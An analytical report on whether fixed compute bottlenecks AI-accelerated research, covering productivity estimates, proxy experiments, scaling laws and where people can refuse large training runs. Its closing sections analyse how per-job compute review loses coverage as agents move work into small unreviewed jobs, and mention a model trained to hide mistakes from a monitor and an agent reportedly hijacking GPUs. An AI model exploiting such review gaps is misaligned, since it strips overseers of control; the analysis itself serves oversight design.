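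In principle, we could check by measuring K, the factor by which researchers have become more productive. If the acceleration came from AI alone, K would need to be about 3.2 with experiment compute fixed, or 1.9 if compute had kept up. If we also allow for the steady contribution of training compute, as in the earlier example, these values rise to 6.5 and 2.8. The available estimates of K don't distinguish between the two cases. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, concludes from the amount of code Anthropic merges that coding agents alone make its researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree, and the result assumes that today's code is as good and as concise as before. The employees' figure of 12 is too high for either case, because even with fixed compute it would imply progress 3.9 times as fast.

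METR and Tadepalli may be answering different questions. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of compute that was only worth adding because of AI. On that reading, METR would be right that most of the acceleration would not have happened without AI, even though it also needed more chips, as Tadepalli argues. His question is more useful for the scarcity argument because answering it shows how much speedup a developer would lose if it got the agents without the extra chips. With K at 2, the developer would speed up by 46 percent instead of 100 percent. Tadepalli concludes that his result supports regulations that restrict research compute, such as the caps proposed by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

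### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

OpenAI's November report includes a survey on how much research staff value compute. OpenAI asked 101 of them how much of their team's compute they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent. The median answer to a separate question about headcount was 40 percent of the team.

If both losses would hurt as much as losing the agents, they hurt equally. In a Cobb–Douglas model with exponent α on compute, that means

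0.7^α = 0.6^(1−α)

Solving for α gives ln 0.6/(ln 0.7 + ln 0.6), or about 0.59. Compute would then matter more to a team than labor, and more than it does in Greenblatt's formula. With this exponent and a constant cost of compute, AI would account for 33 percent of the acceleration in Tadepalli's calculation.

This number is unreliable, however. The two medians come from separate questions, so there may be no single researcher who regards the two losses as equal. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and changing the compute answer by five points in either direction moves α to 0.54 or 0.64. A team might also want to keep colleagues for reasons unrelated to research output, and some of its compute may already be running the agents it wants to keep. A team could perhaps cope with fewer chips for three months by postponing its largest experiments, but it couldn't postpone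 them for years.

The calculation also assumes that ρ is 0, and cuts of 30 or 40 percent are too small to test that assumption.

The survey gives a rough check on claims about productivity. If losing its agents would hurt a team as much as losing 40 percent of its people, then 60 percent of the team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them. Agents therefore make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). This is far below the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported, although they work at a different company with different models. The median researcher may also be understating the value of agents out of reluctance to lose colleagues.

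### More experiments, and more chips for agents

If agents let each researcher test more ideas, the number of experiments should rise. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter grew through 2026, and in August reached the highest level since the company began tracking them in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with greater use of Codex, but that its available compute also grew significantly over the same period.

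The increase could have come from agents writing experiments that people had no time to write, or from more chips shortening the queue. Most likely both happened, as in Tadepalli's model. To separate the two effects, we would need the number of experiments per GPU-hour and the size of each experiment. Size matters because a team could replace one run on 1,000 chips with 50 runs on 20 chips each, increasing its count fiftyfold without using more compute.

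OpenAI has published more detail on what the agents themselves cost. These figures are per researcher per day, at list prices:

| Researcher, ranked by agent usage | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 | Change from September to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Over $600 | $2,400 | +62% |
| 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $23,000 | +105% |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the 90th-percentile researcher's $23,000 a day would rent about 480 H100s around the clock. The 5,000-chip run from the opening example costs $240,000 a day, about as much as the agents of 100 median researchers or ten 90th-percentile researchers. Even allowing for the profit margin in list prices, the agents at a research organization of several hundred people could be using as much compute as several near-frontier experiments.

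So agents now compete seriously for compute with the experiments they help to run. This also makes it harder to separate AI's contribution from that of compute. Part of a rise in labor comes from running more agents on more chips, but in Tadepalli's formula the whole rise appears to come from better models.

Spending can't keep growing this fast for long. At 62 percent a month, the median researcher's usage would grow 18-fold in six months, to more than $40,000 a day. Falling prices per unit of agent work could offset some of the growth, but at some point OpenAI would have to ration agents or give up experiments.

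### No bottleneck while compute grows

A bottleneck is hard to see while a developer keeps adding chips. In the CES formula, if labor and compute both grow tenfold, progress speeds up tenfold whatever the value of ρ. Both sides of the dispute would predict the same result, so a developer that grew this way could never tell which was right.

The supply of chips won't grow quite as fast as the supply of agents, but it doesn't have to. OpenAI planned to roughly triple its compute spending in 2026. The table compares the pace of progress, relative to the starting point, when compute triples and when it stays the same, using Greenblatt's weight of 0.45 on compute.

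| Growth in labor | Compute | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Fixed | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 4 times | Tripled | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 times | Fixed | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 10 times | Tripled | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| 100 times | Fixed | 4.7 | 13 |
| 100 times | Tripled | 11 | 21 |

With ten times the labor and three times the compute, the two values of ρ give results that differ by about 7 percent. METR's interval for Anthropic's acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so no measurement of this kind could detect such a gap. The difference becomes large only when labor grows a hundredfold. METR's finding that no bottleneck is likely within 12 months is therefore compatible with a sceptic's value of ρ, as long as Anthropic keeps getting chips at roughly the recent rate.

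The 2026 measurements are a reason to think compute is less likely to stop AI-driven acceleration soon at developers with growing budgets. They provide very little evidence about what would happen if new chips stopped arriving, because neither company has been in that position.

The review of large runs depends on the value of an extra GPU-hour. In Tadepalli's case of constant costs, the developer adds chips until a GPU-hour contributes no more progress than it did before the agents arrived. If a unit of progress is worth as much as before, λ in the review rule stays the same, and the approval threshold in the first example stays at $1,500. If compute is fixed and researchers become four times as productive, λ rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about $700. A cap on research compute would therefore give a developer a new reason to examine its experiments more closely, which it doesn't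 have if it can simply buy more chips.

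## Can cheap experiments replace expensive ones?

A developer that can't get more chips can also make its experiments smaller. If a run on one chip predicts what would happen on 5,000, research can continue quickly with fixed compute, and little of it will go through the review that large runs get. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Under one estimate, compute and labor are substitutes, and under the other they are complements.

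Small runs have been enough to find several of the most important methods in AI, and they fairly often show which of two options is better. They are much less reliable for predicting how much a method will improve a model trained with millions of times more compute.

### How a proxy experiment works

Researchers usually judge a training method by its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Lower is better. As a model gets more training compute, its loss tends to fall along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use this version:

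L(C) = A/C^α + E

C is training compute, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A sets how far above E the loss curve starts, and α sets how quickly the loss falls toward E as compute increases.

To compare a new method with the current one, a researcher trains small models of several sizes with each method, perhaps using 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP. She fits a curve to each set of losses and extends both curves to the size of the final run. If the new method has the lower predicted loss, she trains a few larger models to check the prediction before anyone relies on it.

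An H100 does somewhat more than 10^18 FLOP of training in an hour at typical efficiency. The one-hour runs in the opening example are therefore at the bottom of this ladder, and the 5,000-chip run is near the top, at about 5×10^24 FLOP. A final run for a leading model takes 10^26 FLOP or more.

Each model also needs suitable hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. If the settings suit one method better than the other, the comparison shows very little about the methods themselves. Trying dozens of learning rates on a very large model would take too much compute, so researchers tune a small model and use a rule to carry the settings over to a large one. Greg Yang and colleagues popularized this approach, called hyperparameter transfer, in 2022.

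### When the better method looks worse

Here is an invented example in which two methods swap places. C is in units of 10^18 FLOP, and both methods have the same E:

Current method: L = 1/C^0.10 + 1.9

New method: L = 1.15/C^0.12 + 1.9

The new method starts out worse, but extra compute helps it more.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss with current method | Loss with new method | Compute the current method needs to match the new one |
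|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.90 | 3.05 | 0.25 times as much |
| 10^19 | 2.69 | 2.77 | 0.39 times |
| 10^20 | 2.53 | 2.56 | 0.62 times |
| 10^21 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.98 times |
| 10^22 | 2.30 | 2.28 | 1.6 times |
| 10^24 | 2.15 | 2.12 | 3.9 times |
| 10^26 | 2.06 | 2.03 | 9.8 times |

Researchers call the last column the compute-equivalent gain. Someone who tested both methods only at 10^18 FLOP would drop the new one, because the current method does equally well there with a quarter of the compute. That would be a mistake at 10^26 FLOP, where the current method would need almost ten times the compute to match the new one.

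Someone who tested at three sizes would see the new method's disadvantage shrink from 0.15 to 0.08 to 0.03, and her fitted curves would cross near 10^21. But this prediction is sensitive to small measurement errors. If she estimated the new method's exponent as 0.11 instead of 0.12 and got everything else right, the predicted crossing would move to about 10^24, a thousand times higher. Mismeasuring the loss at 10^20 by 0.03 would be enough to throw the exponent off by that much.

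At $2 per GPU-hour, the six small runs cost about $300 in total. A pair of confirming runs at 10^22 FLOP would cost about $28,000, and a final run at 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million.

### How often small-scale rankings hold

Developers rarely find out whether a small experiment led them to the wrong choice, because they don't train a second large model with the method they rejected. Magnusson and colleagues did train the alternatives for one common decision, which text to train on. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 collections of text, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and three random starting points. This took about 820,000 H100 hours, or $1.6 million at $2 an hour.

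Experiments on models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two collections of training data would produce the better billion-parameter model in about 80 percent of pairs. Guessing would get half right. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, so about 60 predictions were wrong, presumably most of them between collections of similar quality. Each small model used about 2 percent as much compute as a large one.

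Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the models at one size. This is surprising because only the curves reveal the swap in the invented example, but a curve needs several runs, and errors in fitting it can do as much harm as missing a crossing. The researchers often saw trends cross, though they found it hard to distinguish real crossings from noise. At the largest size, accuracy could have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across runs that differed only in their random starting points.

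Choosing a better measure can replace a lot of compute, at least for some research questions. Small models fail most hard questions, so counting their correct answers provides little information. Magnusson and colleagues also measured the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, which can rise long before the model gets the question right. With this measure, runs using 0.01 percent of the target compute predicted the winner more than 80 percent of the time on several benchmarks, including two coding tests that had looked unpredictable. On two math tests, predictions stayed close to chance.

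However, the gap in compute in this study was modest. A 150-million-parameter model used about a fiftieth of the compute of the models whose results it was used to predict. A leading developer's final run uses about 100 million times as much compute as a one-hour run on one chip.

Results for optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training, are less encouraging. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tests claims that several optimizers are 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice, by comparing ten optimizers at four model sizes. With all of them carefully tuned, the fastest, including one called Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If that trend continues, they would offer almost no benefit in a large model.

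*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a follow-up, complicates the trend. It reports that a modified Muon keeps a speedup of 20 to 30 percent at 1.2 billion parameters, and that its lead grows with longer training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with it finished with a loss 0.04 lower than one trained with AdamW, although the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. The modification does slightly worse at first and pulls ahead only as the learning rate falls, so an agent that stopped unpromising runs early to save compute could easily have rejected it.

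*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) re-examines another change to Muon, this time to a setting called weight decay. About 90 percent of the reported small-scale gain disappeared once the ordinary version was tuned equally carefully. The remaining advantage grew with size, from about 10 to 21 percent of the gain over the untuned version as the parameter count increased eightfold. Small runs had therefore exaggerated the gain, and tests at a single size would not have shown its growth. Agents could do much of the tedious tuning that would prevent such mistakes, but they would need chips for every extra run.

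### What agents have found in small runs

Andrej Karpathy's overnight agent, mentioned earlier as a case for the rival view, ran proxy experiments. According to Fortune (2026), it ran 700 experiments on a small language model in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Each experiment lasted at most five minutes. Karpathy then made the same 20 changes to a larger model, with 24 layers instead of 12. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the gains were additive and that the time needed to match GPT-2 fell by about 11 percent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

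These gains carried over, though only to a model that was still very small. On average, each change cut training time by about 0.6 percent. An effect that small would be very hard to detect by testing one change at a time in large runs, but the agent could try hundreds of ideas in five-minute runs and keep the ones that helped.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026) analyzed the contest's 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. Over that period, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. At that speed, a run costs about 40 cents.

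METR also asked where the ideas came from. Techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries account for a speedup of 6.7 times, adapted techniques for 3.0 and newly invented ones for 1.6, and these factors multiply. Most of the progress therefore came from applying existing knowledge, which makes the speedrun weaker evidence that cheap experiments produce new ideas. But the share of inventions rose over time, and one of the earliest, Muon, came from this contest on eight chips and was later used to train two much larger frontier models from China, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, though its exact speedup may change with size.

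The speedrun's gains look only slightly smaller on a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. But Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, expects that some of the changes won't scale.

Four of the records credit both an AI agent and a person. METR classified the ideas in these records as shallow or moderate, but found that recent human records were not very different. One agent discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, an error people had missed for months. Nobody disclosed how much compute the agents used, how many attempts failed or how closely people directed them. In a July report, METR (2026) added that such accounts are biased towards successes.

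When people work on the speedrun, their time is the main expense. METR later estimated, according to The Decoder, that contributors spend about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, on each 1 percent speedup, mostly on ideas that fail. A thousand runs at the record speed would cost about $400. Researchers whom Forethought interviewed in 2024 similarly said that small experiments are already standard at AI companies and are limited mostly by the time it takes to write the code, which is the first limit that agents remove.

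Small runs become expensive when there are enough of them. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Codex and Claude Code spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. They made about 10,000 runs, used about 14,000 H200 hours and lowered the record by 2 percent, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. Even at the H100 price, the compute would cost $28,000, about the same as the two confirming runs in the invented example.

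Newer models did better in a later comparison by Prime Intellect, where the baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap, and Claude Opus 5 closed 54 percent in about three days. Neither matched the human record, on a task with a clear score and very fast feedback.

### Do the biggest advances need large scale?

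Past progress may have come mostly from a few large improvements, although many small ones can add up. In a guest post for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson divides advances into compute-independent ones, which already help small models, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt without a lot of compute. His team tested three compute-independent advances on a model with about 165 million parameters and found a combined compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5 times. The compute-dependent advances, above all the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gave gains of 10 to 50 times or more. Josephson concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so AI systems with a fixed number of chips would struggle to find the next ones.

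The 3.5 and the 10 to 50 are not directly comparable, because Josephson's team measured the first but took the second from other research. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts the Transformer's gain at 7.2, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7, so 10 to 50 is towards the high end. The only compute-dependent advance Josephson's team tested was multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for its attention mechanism. It didn't lower the small model's loss, but its main purpose is to make a trained model cheaper to run, and a researcher can predict that saving for a large model with a calculation.

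A critic of the post also pointed out that the three largest advances it discusses, the Transformer, multi-query attention and mixture-of-experts (in which each piece of text uses only part of the model), all first appeared in papers whose experiments used about 10^19 FLOP. That is a few hours on one H100, and about a ten-millionth of the compute in a current final training run. If the critic is right, Josephson's conclusion is wrong about discovering new methods, even if these methods become much more valuable with scale.

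The critic acknowledges that developers probably used larger experiments to develop the versions in today's models. These three methods may also be unusual, because a method that saves a lot of compute at many sizes is easy to notice in a small run. A typical improvement at an AI company today may be smaller and harder to predict.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds up the compute used in the papers behind the methods in two large open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For some methods, the compute was either negligible or impossible to work out from the paper. The count leaves out failed experiments that were never published and the tests each developer ran before adopting a method.

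#### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether algorithmic gains depend on scale. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced, at a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, which takes a larger model. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

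They then extended the curves to 2023 and estimated that better algorithms had by then made training 3,360 times as efficient as it would have been with an LSTM. On a log scale, 88 percent of this gain came from the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, both of which help more as compute grows. At 10^16 FLOP, algorithms had improved efficiency only about 20-fold. A developer with a fixed amount of compute should therefore expect much less from new algorithms than the historical trend suggests, even if its agents find good ones.

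Gundlach and colleagues ran small proxy experiments, fitted curves to the results, and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. The Transformer was also far ahead at the smallest sizes, so a researcher with a few chips would have chosen it even without the curves. Small runs could have identified the better architecture and shown roughly whether its advantage was growing. The exact size of the advantage at large scale is less certain, because it depends on small differences between the fitted exponents and nobody has trained an LSTM with 2023-scale compute to check it.

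The second change is a better example of a proxy failing. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used small models to work out how to divide compute between model size and training text, and recommended too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the rule in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested but differ more at larger sizes. By 2023, following the old rule would have required 3.7 times as much compute as following the new one. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small sizes and partly to two flaws in the method: the parameter count left out part of the model, and the learning rate took the same time to build up in every run. A more careful analyst might have caught those two flaws without any large runs.

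Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some methods might make small models worse but large ones better. An agent that scales up only the methods that do best in its small runs would miss these.

Researchers in the Forethought interviews gave two possible examples of techniques that work only in larger models. One was generative adversarial networks, in which two models train by competing with each other. The other was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. One interviewee thought RLHF might do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2, even though it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4, and suggested experimenting with the smallest model that still shows the effect.

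The second example needs a capable model but not a large training run. A developer that already has a model like GPT-4 can test a new way of fine-tuning it (training it a little further) with a small fraction of the original compute. One interviewee thought talent limited this work more than compute did. So some methods that fail on small models can still be studied with fairly little compute, and agents could work on many of them at once.

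The five interviewees still thought compute would limit them. They guessed that a company with 900 times as much cognitive labor, and compute growing at its usual rate, would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast.

Josephson notes that DeepSeek, a developer with fewer chips, used 2.79 million GPU-hours for the final run of DeepSeek-V3, while the largest version of Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek's run was also smaller than the 5,000-chip run in the opening example. Josephson attributes much of the difference to methods that work best at large scale, so DeepSeek was able to develop or adapt such methods without the largest compute budget. However, the DeepSeek figure excludes the compute used for its experiments, which could have been considerable.

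### Have near-frontier experiments become rarer?

If good research requires near-frontier experiments, better small runs won't help much. Davidson disputed that premise in his note for Forethought, arguing that such experiments have become rarer without slowing algorithmic progress. The reply was that each developer can keep running as many as before if its spending on experiments grows along with its models. Suppose a company spends half as much on experiments as on its final run, and each experiment costs a thousandth as much as that run. It can afford 500 experiments whether the final run costs $1 million or $100 million.

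Denain and Wu's estimate gives a rough idea of how many large experiments OpenAI could have run in 2024. If final runs took a tenth of its research and development compute that year, the rest was nine times as much. A third of that would be enough for 300 experiments at 1 percent of the size of all those final runs combined, or 30 at 10 percent. Davidson guesses that OpenAI's largest runs once took much less than 10 percent of its compute, so it may have had room for even more such experiments then. Room for 300 is hardly a shortage, and the progress OpenAI made under those conditions can't show that it would have done well with none.

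Davidson's argument is stronger for the world as a whole, where fewer organizations can now afford experiments near the frontier. They also share less of what they learn, so companies often learn nothing from each other's tests. For a developer's own research, the number of near-frontier experiments it runs itself matters more than the worldwide number.

His other premise, that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, is also hard to verify. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate depends on which models researchers compare new ones with. For example, a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts method gains about 63 percent a year in efficiency over LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage increases with compute. The same series shows no growth when compared with ordinary Transformers, because it stays twice as efficient as they are. Steady measured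 progress could therefore partly reflect bigger budgets, even if researchers were finding fewer new methods.

This history gives neither side much support. Josephson suggests a middle position in Epoch AI's newsletter, arguing that the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small for a leading developer, yet large enough to reveal many compute-dependent effects. Running a hundred H100s for a week provides about 2×10^22 FLOP and costs $34,000. That is about one five-thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP final run, so few people would call it near-frontier, but it is more than 10,000 times the size of a one-hour run on one chip.

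This seems the most plausible account of how developers work now. If it is right, fixed compute still limits them, because they can't run thousands of experiments of this size every week.

### Finding an idea and confirming it

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing finding an idea with confirming that it works at a larger scale. The Transformer paper shows that researchers can find a major idea with little compute, but a developer may still need larger tests to be confident in an idea. Agents that produce more ideas will also produce more candidates for those tests.

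Suppose agents come up with 1,000 ideas, of which 20 would help in the final model. They test each idea at 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP, which costs about $150 per idea in total. If this screening passes 80% of the good ideas and rejects 80% of the bad ones, 16 good ideas and 196 bad ones pass. Testing all 212 at 10^22 FLOP would cost about $3 million, roughly 20 times as much as the screening. With 10,000 ideas, both costs would be ten times as high. If compute is fixed, the extra ideas have to wait for the larger tests.

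Developers can shorten the queue by adding a round of tests at 10^21 FLOP. This round costs about $1,400 per idea, and with the same accuracy it would leave about 13 good ideas and 39 bad ones. Testing those at 10^22 FLOP would cost about $700,000, for a total of about $1 million including the extra round. The developer saves two thirds of the money but loses three more good ideas. This assumes that the mistakes in each round are independent, which is doubtful. An idea that helps only large models will tend to fail every small test, so the lost ideas will mostly be the kind of method that Gundlach and colleagues found so valuable.

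A developer can also confirm many ideas at once. Karpathy tested his agent's changes together on the larger model, rather than in 20 separate runs, to find out whether they helped overall. A company could test hundreds of changes in a single run on 5,000 chips. But the changes may interfere with one another. When Gundlach and colleagues combined improvements they had tested separately, the total gain was 7.9 times, while multiplying the individual gains predicted 21.7 times. A combined run can also show an overall gain even when one of the changes is harmful.

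Better proxies won't eliminate large runs while a mistake in the final run is so expensive. Suppose a bundle of changes that did well in every small test still has a one in ten chance of ruining a $140 million run. A test at 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million. If it has a 50% chance of revealing the problem, it saves $7 million on average. The developer should pay for this test even if agents have made every earlier experiment almost free. But those earlier experiments will already have determined which changes are in the bundle.

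## What does control of large runs leave uncontrolled?

Agents may find a better training method in a thousand small runs that nobody reviews. But the method won't improve a frontier model until the developer trains one with it, which takes a large run that people can refuse. At best, the people reviewing that run catch the discovery late, but before it has any effect.

A frontier run is hard to miss. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built the model with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs. A developer can also hold such a run back. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, would stay on hold during smaller-scale training and tests. It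 restarted the run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

In a guest post for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson estimates that perhaps 99 percent of the gain from past algorithms came from methods that need a lot of compute to show their value. A critic replied that researchers first tested several of these methods in small experiments. Even so, if a method brings most of its benefit only in a large run, a person who refuses the run withholds most of that benefit.

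### From a small test to the final run

Multi-query attention, one of the methods Josephson studied, shows how long the route can be. Attention lets a language model use earlier text when it produces the next token, or piece of text. In the standard design, attention has many parallel units called heads, and each stores its own numbers for every earlier token. In multi-query attention, the heads in a layer share one set.

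Take an invented model with 80 layers, 64 heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. It stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, at two bytes per number:

2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 2.6 megabytes per token

A text of 100,000 tokens then needs 262 gigabytes, more than three H100s can hold. With multi-query attention it needs 4.1 gigabytes.

In 2019, researchers tested the method mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern and its benefits were not obvious. It became important as models grew, and developers used it in PaLM, Falcon and StarCoder. Josephson's team found no gain from using it to train a small model. A developer that judged methods only by their loss in small runs could easily have dropped it.

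Suppose a research agent proposed a method like this today. It might not have to invent the method, since agents have become good at rerunning published work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI system must use a paper's code and data to reproduce its results. Systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and saturated the test 15 months later. The table uses the prices from the earlier examples to show where a person could stop the agent's method.

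| Stage | Compute cost | What a person could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Small tests | About $300 | Usually nothing, because the jobs start without review |
| Two confirming runs at 10^22 FLOP | $28,000 | The runs |
| Adding the method to the shared training code | Almost none | The code change |
| Test on 5,000 chips for four weeks | $6.7 million | The run, or this method's place in it |
| Final run | $140 million or more | The run, or this method's place in it |
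| Release or internal use | Depends on use | The finished model |

A person has many chances to refuse the method. The best time is shortly before the final run, when the evidence is nearly complete and removing the method gives up only its expected benefit. Once the run is under way, removing a change to the model's design usually means restarting the run.

By the time a method reaches a large run, it is one of many. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI companies regularly find improvements worth a factor of about 1.2 in compute, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. If a final run includes ten independent improvements of 1.2 each, together they are worth a factor of about six, although none of them looks important. A reviewer could carefully check the run's cost and purpose and approve it without understanding any of the ten.

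Code review is a better place to examine a single change, but human reviewers are already short of time. Anthropic compares its shortage of human code reviewers to Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Under this law, the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole. If human review used to take a tenth of the time needed for a change, agents can make the whole process at most ten times as fast, unless people review less. So a developer in a hurry has a strong incentive to let agents check more of the code.

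A discovery can also "take effect" earlier than the best case allows. A 5,000-chip test can produce a capable model, which employees or agents may use long before any release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* provides for this danger by requiring safeguards during development for a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it.

### Gains without a new large run

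A developer can also improve a model after training it. Josephson left methods for doing this out of his measurements, but he warns that gains below a given amount of compute make it hard to set compute thresholds for regulation. A company has the same problem when it sets its own compute threshold for approving runs.

#### Fine-tuning

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, explains how the team turned an existing language model into an agent called ROME. Before the final stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the team trained the model further on about 800 billion tokens of code, reasoning and records of agents at work. ROME has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). Training takes about 6 FLOP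 per active parameter per token, so this step needed roughly

6 × (3×10^9) × (8×10^11) ≈ 1.4×10^22 FLOP

That is about 10,000 H100 hours, or $20,000, and one seven-thousandth of the compute for a final run at 10^26 FLOP. The team says that with this compute the model learned to break tasks into parts, use tools and recover from its own errors.

A developer using the review rule's $1,500 threshold would check this job before it started, but a developer that reviewed only runs on thousands of chips would miss it.

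#### Generated training data

About 300 billion of ROME's 800 billion training tokens came from other AI models. The team couldn't find enough good examples in public code, so it had strong models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Anthropic's Claude, attempt tasks in test environments. It then trained ROME on records of their successes and corrected failures.

Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. If Qwen3-Coder, which has 35 billion active parameters, had written all the records, generating them would have taken at least 2×10^22 FLOP, about four times as much as training ROME on them. But each attempt at a task can run separately on a few chips, so a developer could produce them all without submitting a large job.

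#### Tools and instructions

The software around ROME gives it a to-do list that persists between sessions and lets it hand parts of a task to sub-agents. Users can add instructions and tools for specialized work, such as building iPhone apps, without retraining the model. *Let It Flow* warns that an agent can do much worse in practice if the software manages its context differently than it did in training. Writing new instructions takes almost no compute, but an agent that works longer because of them will use more.

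The same kind of change can have more serious effects in a stronger model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity because, "with the right tools and access", it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems. OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and restrict that access for everyone else. So people can change what Astra can do for a given user without retraining it or starting any job that a compute reviewer would see.

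#### Faster inference

A faster way of running a model lets the same chips do more work, though it doesn't make any single answer better. FlashAttention, one of the three methods behind the 3.5-fold training gain in Josephson's small model, computes ordinary attention while moving less data in memory. A developer can use it with a finished model because it leaves the calculation essentially unchanged.

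Doubling the speed of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform would increase output about as much as adding another 30,000, without new chips or a training run to approve.

### How coverage can fall under the same rule

Gains like these, and the low cost of small experiments, could move a developer's compute into jobs nobody reviews. In an example with invented numbers, a developer runs 1,000 jobs a month and reviews the largest 5 percent, which use 80 percent of the compute. Agents then find ways to do half of that large-scale work in small jobs.

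| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Large jobs | 50 jobs, 800,000 GPU-hours | 25 jobs, 400,000 GPU-hours |
| Small jobs | 950 jobs, 200,000 GPU-hours | 2,850 jobs, 600,000 GPU-hours |
| Compute in reviewed jobs | 80% | 40% |

If the developer set its threshold by job size, coverage falls to 40 percent even though nobody changed, broke or tried to get around the rule. The reviewers would probably notice only that they had half as many proposals to read. Reviewing the largest 5 percent of the new total would add 119 small jobs to the 25 large ones but raise coverage to only about 42 percent.

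To get back to 80 percent, people would have to read 1,925 proposals a month instead of 50. At ten minutes each, that would take about 320 hours instead of eight. The job records from real clusters mostly predate research agents, so we can't tell from them whether this will happen.

A developer might welcome a shift to small jobs, since they start sooner and waste less when they fail. But people would no longer control most of the compute through per-job approval.

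### What a compute budget can limit

A developer can restore part of this control by giving each team or agent a compute budget. If a team gets 1 million GPU-hours a month, a thousand small jobs use as much of that budget as one large job of the same total size, so splitting up an experiment doesn't avoid the limit.

The limit restricts how much compute the team uses, but not what the team uses it for. The agent's budget of 10,000 GPU-hours a month in the earlier example is worth about $20,000. That would just about pay for the further training that ROME needed. It would also have paid for an AI safety project at Anthropic. According to gentic.news, Claude agents in that project closed 97 percent of a performance gap for about $18,000, while two human researchers closed about 23 percent in a week. The same number of GPU-hours could be used to train a model to hide its mistakes from a monitor,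 and the accounts would show no difference between that and the safety project.

Even a limit on the amount of compute gets weaker over time. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. If that continued for two years, 10,000 GPU-hours would do what takes 90,000 today. A developer that wanted to limit what its agents can achieve would have to keep lowering their compute budget.

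### Compute that goes to another purpose

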